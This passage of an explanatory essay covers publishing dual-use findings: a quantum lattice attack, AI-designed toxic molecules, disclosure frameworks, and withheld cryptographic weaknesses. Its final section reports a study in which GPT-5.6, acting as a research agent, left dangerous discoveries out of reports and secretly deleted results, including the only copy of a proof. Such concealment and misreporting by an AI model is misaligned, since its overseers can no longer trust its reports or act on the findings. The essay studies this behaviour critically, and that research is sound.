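The attack needs so much computation partly because the amount grows very quickly with the number of components in a structured lattice, though only slowly with the size of each component. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep each component at size 256 and add more components for higher security. So the attack works best on very large components, which these standards don't use.

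In the invented example, the assessor had only one key size to consider. Here she would need to ask which variable the new rule covers. Even a correct headline that an attack "scales better" could mislead people about a system that grows in a different way.

Even Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, changed his emphasis once he could read the paper. Before its release, he wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were not really post-quantum, but that current encryption was in no imminent danger. Afterwards, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce the overhead of extra components, as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

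CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but left open the "key question" of whether they would endanger the standards. Ryan asked whether the result breaks the standards and answered, "Not yet." Aaronson pointed out that the overheads of such algorithms "can be and very often are improved".

Some evidence suggests that AI will speed up this work. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) used language models to design circuits, the sequences of operations that a quantum computer carries out. In seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed significantly less of two scarce resources than the best earlier designs. This work did not concern the lattice attack, and better circuits alone would not make that attack practical. Cutting the resources needed for every operation to a tenth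 would reduce a total of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ only to about 2⁹⁹⁷. A practical attack would require a new mathematical idea, probably one that deals with the extra components.

No existing quantum computer could run the attack. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, which is why Ryan says protecting encryption is more urgent than protecting signatures. A message that has to stay secret for thirty years could be exposed if anyone makes the attack practical within that time.

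Publication also helped defenders. Three other papers released the same day strengthened confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit. CIRG recommended developing more alternatives to the current standards and building systems that can switch quickly between methods. It also advised people to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

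Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) and Ben-Sasson saw no immediate threat but thought the findings deserved attention. Each co-founded a company in the field, and Ben-Sasson favours wider use of a competing approach that he has spent years researching. But their view of the present danger agrees with the panel's.

### What a failed attempt to extend a result proves

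Anthropic's failure to turn the attack into a practical threat is evidence that doing so is hard, but not that it is impossible. The evidence is stronger if the company was more likely to find a practical version had one existed. Suppose there was a 30% chance that a practical version existed, and the company had a 40% chance of finding it if so. After a failed attempt, the chance that one exists falls to about 20%. If the company had been 90% likely to find it, the chance would fall to about 4%.

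Outsiders can't make this estimate if they know only that the company tried. A weekend's work and six months of work by a hundred AI agents could both be reported as "we could not extend the attack". CIRG asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. These details would make a reported failure far more informative. Attackers could also learn from them which approaches to skip, but in cryptography the details would probably be more useful to defenders, because many more of them are looking for attacks.

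One team's failure is also weak evidence about methods it didn't try. In July, Claude attacked HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that was not yet in use. A separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical route, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. If either team had failed, someone could still have found the other's route. CIRG also mentions a separate line of attack on structured lattices that needs no quantum computer, though its theoretical gain is slight.

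An attack's failure is more reassuring if somebody can explain it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that the attack on HAWK does not transfer to Falcon, a related scheme, because Falcon relies on a different hard problem. Attacking Falcon would therefore require more than a faster version of the same method.

A proof that a method can't work is better still. In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. In August, three researchers proved that the algorithm could not solve its intended problem. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that correcting the analysis would therefore not help. But their proof covered only that algorithm, and someone could still find a different one that works.

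Anthropic reported a failed attempt, which is weaker evidence than an explanation or a proof but still quite good evidence about the near future. If a company with some of the world's strongest AI models could not make the attack practical, a criminal with a public model is unlikely to do it next month. The failure is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because AI models will improve and many more people can now work on the problem. If twenty teams each have an independent 3% chance of finding a practical version, there is about a 46% chance that at least one will.

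### Toxic molecules on a computer

People can often check a prediction in cryptography on a computer, but a prediction in chemistry may be just as easy to produce and much harder to check. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues describe a well-known example in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). For a conference on the misuse of science, they took a model that proposed new drugs and normally avoided toxic molecules, and made it look for toxic ones instead.

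In less than six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above a threshold the researchers set. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in its training data. Others were new, and the model predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon. The researchers did not make any of them.

The model passed a real test when it found known weapons that were missing from its training data, as the oceanographer's formula did when it correctly predicted the second half of the year. This showed that the model could search in the right area, but not how many of the other molecules would be as toxic as predicted. Even with a few correct answers, thousands of the 40,000 predictions could be wrong.

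The most alarming predictions were also among the least certain. Any prediction that a molecule was more toxic than every known weapon was outside the tested range, because it exceeded every value in the public record. Picking the highest scores from a long list makes the predictions even less reliable, since some molecules score highly only because the model overestimated their toxicity.

Someone who wanted to use such a prediction would still have to find out whether the molecule could be made, get the materials, make it without poisoning himself, and check that it was stable and as toxic as the model predicted. These steps take laboratory skill and equipment, and laws in many countries restrict some of the materials. He could lose months to a wrong prediction, whereas DeBono lost almost nothing on a wrong guess.

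Anyone able to do all this could probably make a known chemical weapon instead, one that is already known to work. The new molecules would therefore add little to what most misusers could already do, even if many of the predictions were right. They would matter more to a well-equipped group that had a reason to want a new substance, and to anyone who later found an easy way to tell the correct predictions from the wrong ones.

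An editor considering a paper about such a model could ask how often chemists' tests have confirmed its predictions of harmless properties, such as how well a substance dissolves. Besides the average accuracy, she would need to know how accurate the most extreme predictions were, because a misuser would try those first.

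## Deciding whether and how to publish

An editor deciding whether to publish a paper has to estimate both how much it would help people misuse the results and how much good it would do, then compare the two. A paper that helps burglars, for example, may help hotels even more.

Suppose the paper on hotel key cards would raise the chance of a successful break-in by two percentage points for each of the 500 burglars who might use it, and each break-in costs $2,000. The expected added harm is 500 × 0.02 × $2,000, or $20,000. If publication also prevents 100 break-ins because hotels change their locks, it saves $200,000, and the editor should publish the paper.

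The calculation is just as easy for a virus, but the figures are much harder to trust. Suppose ten people might misuse a paper, the paper raises each person's chance of causing a pandemic by one in 100,000, and a pandemic would kill ten million people. Publishing the paper would then add 1,000 expected deaths. If it raised each person's chance by only one in a million, it would add 100, and no trial could show which figure was right. Lewis and colleagues usually treat such uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. For the same reason, they highly value information that clarifies the size of a hazard.

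An editor can also weigh benefit against harm separately for each part of a manuscript. If a paper shows how to defeat a hotel key card, hotels may get nearly all their benefit from learning that the card is insecure, while burglars benefit mainly from the instructions. Publishing only the warning would then keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

Publishing has benefits other than security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave these out, including economic growth, better monitoring of what scientists do with public money, and more civilian control over science. A paper might therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

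### Whether defenders can use the knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what attackers and defenders gain from published knowledge, and call the result its offence-defence balance. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether attackers read and understand research, how much else they would need, and whether they could turn defensive knowledge to their own use. A description of a new alarm, for example, can help a burglar avoid it.

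How much publication helps defenders depends on how many more people would then work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it would cost to spread. These factors favor publishing software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws themselves, so keeping them secret offers less protection.

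Suppose burglars exploit a flaw in a hotel lock twice a month while few of them know about it, but would exploit it ten times a month if researchers published it. The manufacturer needs two months to produce a fix. The table shows break-ins over two years.

| What the researchers do | How far the fix spreads | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | There is no fix | 48 |
| Publish at once | Every lock, after two months | 20 |
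| Tell the manufacturer, then publish after two months | Every lock | 4 |
| Tell the manufacturer, then publish after two months | Half the locks | 114 |
| Publish at once | No fix is possible | 240 |

Publishing the same paper can prevent most of the break-ins or cause five times as many. If the researchers told the manufacturer but never published, and half the locks still got the fix, there would be only 26 break-ins. Publishing after two months would lead to fewer than that only if it got the fix into more than 90% of locks. So once a fix exists, publishing improves security mainly by pushing people to install it.

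Physical locks are hard to fix. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. He wrote that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed, short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, their reaction was partly a clash of cultures, since computer security researchers usually publish flaws.

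Biological weaknesses can be even harder to fix, because the human body can't be updated like software. There is still no vaccine for HIV, for example. The case for publishing is stronger when scientists can develop a treatment within a reasonable time, and Lewis and colleagues report that some experts credited the mousepox paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. But a drug takes years to develop, and someone then has to make it and get it to patients.

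Some knowledge is of almost no use to defenders. A blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. If two hostile countries both get the blueprint, each becomes more able to destroy the other's cities, though Shevlane and Dafoe note that each may also deter the other.

Misuse of AI may exploit useful habits that people can't easily give up, such as recognising each other by voice. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Software that detects fakes is of limited help. When the team behind Grover, a fake-news model, removed the articles its detector caught, the remaining fakes were harder to detect. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe, writing mostly about fake text and voices, tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in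 computer security. AI models that find software flaws are closer to that field, because programmers can patch the flaws.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do more good than harm. If each decides alone and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The most optimistic laboratory determines the outcome, however carefully the others consider the risks. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

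Laboratories that publish because they expect their rivals to do so have given up on restraint. The unilateralist's curse can arise without this reasoning. Even if every laboratory is honest and careful and wants the best outcome, at least one of them will probably still publish the result.

Before publishing, a laboratory can consider whether others have the same result and have kept quiet. If they have, their silence would be evidence that the laboratory has misjudged the danger. But the others may be silent because they don't have the result, and asking them could give it away. A review board that all the laboratories trust could ask on the laboratory's behalf.

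Requiring at least six of the ten laboratories to vote for publication would help even more, reducing the chance of a wrong decision to about one in 7,000. But real laboratories read the same papers and share assumptions, so they would often make the same mistake, and the vote would reduce the risk by less than this.

Giving every reviewer a veto lets the most pessimistic one decide, which can block papers that would do good. If each of ten reviewers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to such a paper, at least one will block it about 65% of the time. Still, a mistaken veto is easier to correct than a mistaken publication, because an editor can publish a blocked paper later but can't make readers forget a published one.

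### The options between printing everything and nothing

| Option | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Results that help defenders more than misusers | Nobody can take it back |
| Omitted details | Warnings that are useful without the method | Readers can't check the work, and skilled ones may fill the gap |
| Staged disclosure | Flaws that a known party can fix | The result may leak, or come out before the fix has spread |
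| Controlled access | Work that needs outside experts but not the public | Someone has to choose the recipients, and any of them may leak it |
| Withholding | Severe harms with no good defence | Defenders can't prepare, and others may make the same discovery |

Staged disclosure means telling those who can assess or fix a danger first, and publishing later. Its success depends on what people do during the delay. OpenAI called its gradual release of GPT-2 in 2019 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, a Brown University student who replicated the model with a colleague, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. A month is reasonable for software because programmers can write a patch in that time. Nobody was developing a similar fix for readers' trust in fluent text, so waiting six months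 instead of one made little difference to when people would be safe.

Controlled access can fail by being too tight. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a biosecurity expert complains that the government gives the people who screen synthetic DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. Screeners may therefore miss orders they are supposed to stop.

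The eleven experts disagreed about secrecy in general. One thought excessive caution currently did much more harm than carelessness, and that a few people had used secrecy to gain influence their record didn't justify. Another would disclose information publicly only when it was absolutely necessary to reach the intended audience. Both could accept wider sharing among professionals, because the first was complaining mainly about what colleagues kept from each other, and the second was worried about disclosure to the general public.

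Fewer of these options remain as a project goes on. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in the laboratory. According to Lewis and colleagues, a US advisory board considered his paper, and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, only after the researchers had submitted them to journals. The board recommended against publication, and a moratorium and many international meetings followed. By then it was too late to withhold the main finding, and the argument was about the details.

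### Botulinum toxin type H

The researchers who withheld a new botulinum toxin's genetic sequence in 2013 asked the journal for permission, since scientists normally deposit such sequences in a public database. The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin against it.

That reason supported secrecy towards the public but weakened the case for secrecy towards other laboratories, which needed the material to develop an antitoxin. When those laboratories got the strain, they found that existing antitoxins worked. Nobody outside the original team could have discovered this from the papers.

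This doesn't prove that the researchers should have published the sequence. If existing antitoxins really had failed, a public sequence could have been dangerous for years. The mistake was more likely the delay in letting qualified laboratories test the claim. Lewis and colleagues thought the benefits of at least limited disclosure might outweigh the risks.

They also quote the scientist Keim, who wrote in a later commentary that it is unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". The only laboratory with a sequence has an advantage over its rivals even if its motives are good, which is a reason to let someone else decide who gets access.

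### RAND's forms and risk matrix

In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) tried to create a routine process for deciding whether and how to publish. They work at RAND and designed the process for research at its Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. It covers hazardous information, so a laboratory that also handles dangerous materials would need to adapt it.

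Before a project gets approval, its leader fills in a short form, which usually takes less than half an hour. The form covers what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, how bad the harm could be, and what benefits the world would lose without the work. A leader who expects no hazardous information can stop after one question. Within eight weeks of the project's start, and no later than its midpoint, the team completes a longer form of 16 questions. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication, to catch unexpected hazards.

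The team scores several answers from 1 to 5. For likelihood, 1 means "almost no chance" and 5 means "almost certainly", on a scale adapted from one that American intelligence agencies use. For consequences, 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic. The team averages each set of scores, converts the averages into what Atanda and colleagues call anchored scores, and finds the matching cell in a five-by-five grid, where each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

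| Risk group | Recommended decision |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restriction |
| Intermediate | Do the research, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

In their example, a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls in the intermediate group, so the team would publish its results without the method. The score isn't final, because the organisation's leaders also read the written answers and can consult a board that includes outside experts in difficult cases.

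Atanda and colleagues admit that such grids work badly for unlikely disasters. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can fall into the same row, so two studies that each risked a million deaths would get the same recommendation, even though the expected toll would be 100 for one and 10,000 for the other. Atanda and colleagues advise calculating the expected harm directly in such cases, where the estimates are also least reliable.

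Averaging can also hide an important score. Four scores of 2 have the same average as one 5 and three 1s, but the 5 may be the only answer that matters. Reviewers should also check that the team scored how much disclosure would change the danger, because a well-known danger can be likely and severe even if a new report adds nothing to it.

The process relies on an organisation to judge itself, and its leaders keep the final decision even when they consult the board. That is a weakness, but the forms do record who expected what, and when. The forms also come early enough for a team to change its plans. Sharing results on a need-to-know basis may be harder than the table implies. One expert consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it.

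### What preprint servers let through

Few manuscripts get this much attention. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms from American and international lists of dangerous agents and techniques, which left 2,361 papers. They then used GPT-4.1, an AI model, to score the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on each of 17 signs of dual-use content.

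The model gave 232 of the 1,000 papers (23.2%) an average of at least 3 on one or more of these signs. This percentage applies only to papers the search had already picked out. If the rest of the 2,361 were similar, the model would have flagged about 1% of all the preprints.

The 1% figure may be too high or too low. GPT-4.1 didn't read the methods sections, which contain most of the details a misuser would want. A second AI model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of warnings depends heavily on the choice of model. GPT-4.1 also scored each paper three times, and its scores were not consistent enough on any of the 17 signs to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions.

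A high score also doesn't mean that a paper offers any uplift. A model given only an abstract can identify a dangerous subject, but it can't determine whether a misuser already has the result. Such a tool could help a server's staff choose which papers an expert should read, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting papers.

Sharma and colleagues argue that existing checks are weak. Between 2017 and 2019 a group of journals tried a form with a free-text box where authors declared any dual-use oversight, but it didn't record how anyone had assessed the risk. BioRxiv also screens submissions, but it prioritizes speed, and according to Sharma and colleagues its dual-use policy has not changed meaningfully since the rise of generative AI. These gaps also limit what journals can do, because rejecting a paper that is already on bioRxiv withholds almost nothing.

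### The weaknesses withheld in December 2026

After finding cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide under pressure what to withhold. They said on 5 December that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and programmers can't patch them like coding mistakes. Fixing them requires replacing the affected methods with post-quantum standards, which the companies said rely on different mathematics.

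On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, urged operators of national security systems to speed up that move. The *New York Times* reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies announced no pause in their statement. They said they test their models' abilities before release and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But they agreed to more secrecy, including about exactly when they had made the discoveries, and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

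Withholding details hinders defenders less here than it did with the botulinum toxin. A laboratory can't easily develop an antitoxin without the toxin or its sequence, but a bank that receives a credible warning can move to post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. The companies could therefore keep the method secret and still tell people to switch standards.

The warning could have been clearer. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes the disclosure as messy and confusing. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses broke them completely. Without these details, people online spread rumours that common forms of encryption had collapsed and that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Many also had to distinguish these findings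 from Anthropic's published lattice papers, which concern different systems. The companies issued their statement only after a week of this confusion.

Outsiders also have to trust the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat. The toxin case shows how wrong a small group can be about its own discovery, although a mathematical attack is usually easier to check than a toxin. Letting a few independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence would reduce the risk of such a mistake without making the method public.

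### Goldwasser's case against a slowdown

Goldwasser argues that disclosing discoveries carefully should be treated separately from slowing discovery itself. She supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to assess a danger and respond, and welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She opposes slowing discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, so less research would leave everyone knowing less about which systems deserve that trust. She also writes that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories".

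This doesn't undermine her support for careful disclosure, because that needs only temporary secrecy, while a pause in research would have to stay effective for as long as rivals kept looking.

The best argument for a pause is that a company's own discoveries can leak. Each new attack gives thieves and disloyal employees more to steal, and if everyone already knows they should replace the old standards, finding another weakness in them does little to help defenders. This argument is much weaker for research on the new standards, because finding a flaw before most organisations have switched could save them from replacing everything twice. A narrow limit on developing attacks against systems already being replaced would therefore be easier to defend than a general pause, though it still wouldn't stop a foreign laboratory from developing them.

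### How long a secret lasts

Two companies found the weaknesses separately, but that doesn't show how soon anyone else will. Suppose three other groups each have a 5% chance of finding them in any month. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in roughly seven months. The chance that at least one group finds the weaknesses by then is about 66%, and within two years it is more than 97%. If each group's monthly chance is only 1%, the figures are about 19% and just over 50%.

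The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but it would help to know. Suppose each found four. If three were the same, each company found three quarters of what the other did, which suggests that there were only about five to find and that a similar rival would probably find most of them. If only one was the same, there may be about sixteen. Each particular weakness would then be harder for a rival to find, but fixing the known ones would leave many others.

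This kind of estimate assumes that the searchers work independently and that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. But two leading AI companies may use similar methods and find the same easy weaknesses first. They also have models that most other groups lack, so their success is weak evidence of what a criminal gang could find.

The announcement probably shortened the time the result will stay secret, since rivals now know there is something to find. Defenders may not notice when someone else finds it. A friendly researcher who makes the same discovery would probably report it, but a hostile intelligence service would use it quietly. Months without a report are therefore only modest evidence that nobody else has the result.

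Defenders should set their deadline by the fastest plausible rival, not the average one. The companies brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner. Other organisations may take much longer. A secret that lasts only until July 2027 would protect the companies but leave a slower bank exposed, so the value of withholding depends on the effort to get other organisations to move too.

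### When an AI agent makes the discovery

All these options depend on a person knowing about the result and being able to decide what to do with it. As AI models do more research by themselves, they may make that decision before a person does.

*GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The researchers told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. They also said that it had to report its progress to an organisation, that it could send no other message, and that such reports often leaked to the military. The prompt described the discovery without calling it dangerous and listed two or three routine findings beside it. The researchers used eight main discoveries in each of mathematics, biology and physics, and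 five of the eight were dual-use.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous discovery out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes it deleted the result and didn't report it. In one mathematics episode it deleted the only copy of a proof that would have broken much of today's encryption, then reported only the ordinary findings. In another case, though, it reported a similar result and recommended giving it the highest priority. The other three models rarely deleted a discovery, and always reported the deletion when they did.

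The percentages describe an extreme situation. The warning about leaks gave the models a strong reason to keep quiet, and they had no private way to alert someone they trusted. Because no human could repeat the discovery, secrecy would also last much longer than usual. The models may have suspected the scenario was invented. With a secure channel and no mention of the military, GPT-5.6 might have reported far more.

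Leaving a discovery out of a report that is likely to leak can be reasonable if the result is kept and someone responsible can learn of it later. Secretly deleting the result prevents both. If the models had deleted their findings about the real cryptographic weaknesses, the companies would have had nothing to report to the government and might have concluded that their models couldn't find any. Another company's model could still have found the same weaknesses the next month.

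Developers can make this less likely by giving research agents a confidential way to report hazards and by keeping copies of the agents' work that the agents can't delete. They also need to check those copies against the reports, because a report that mentions only routine findings looks the same whether the agent found nothing else or hid something.
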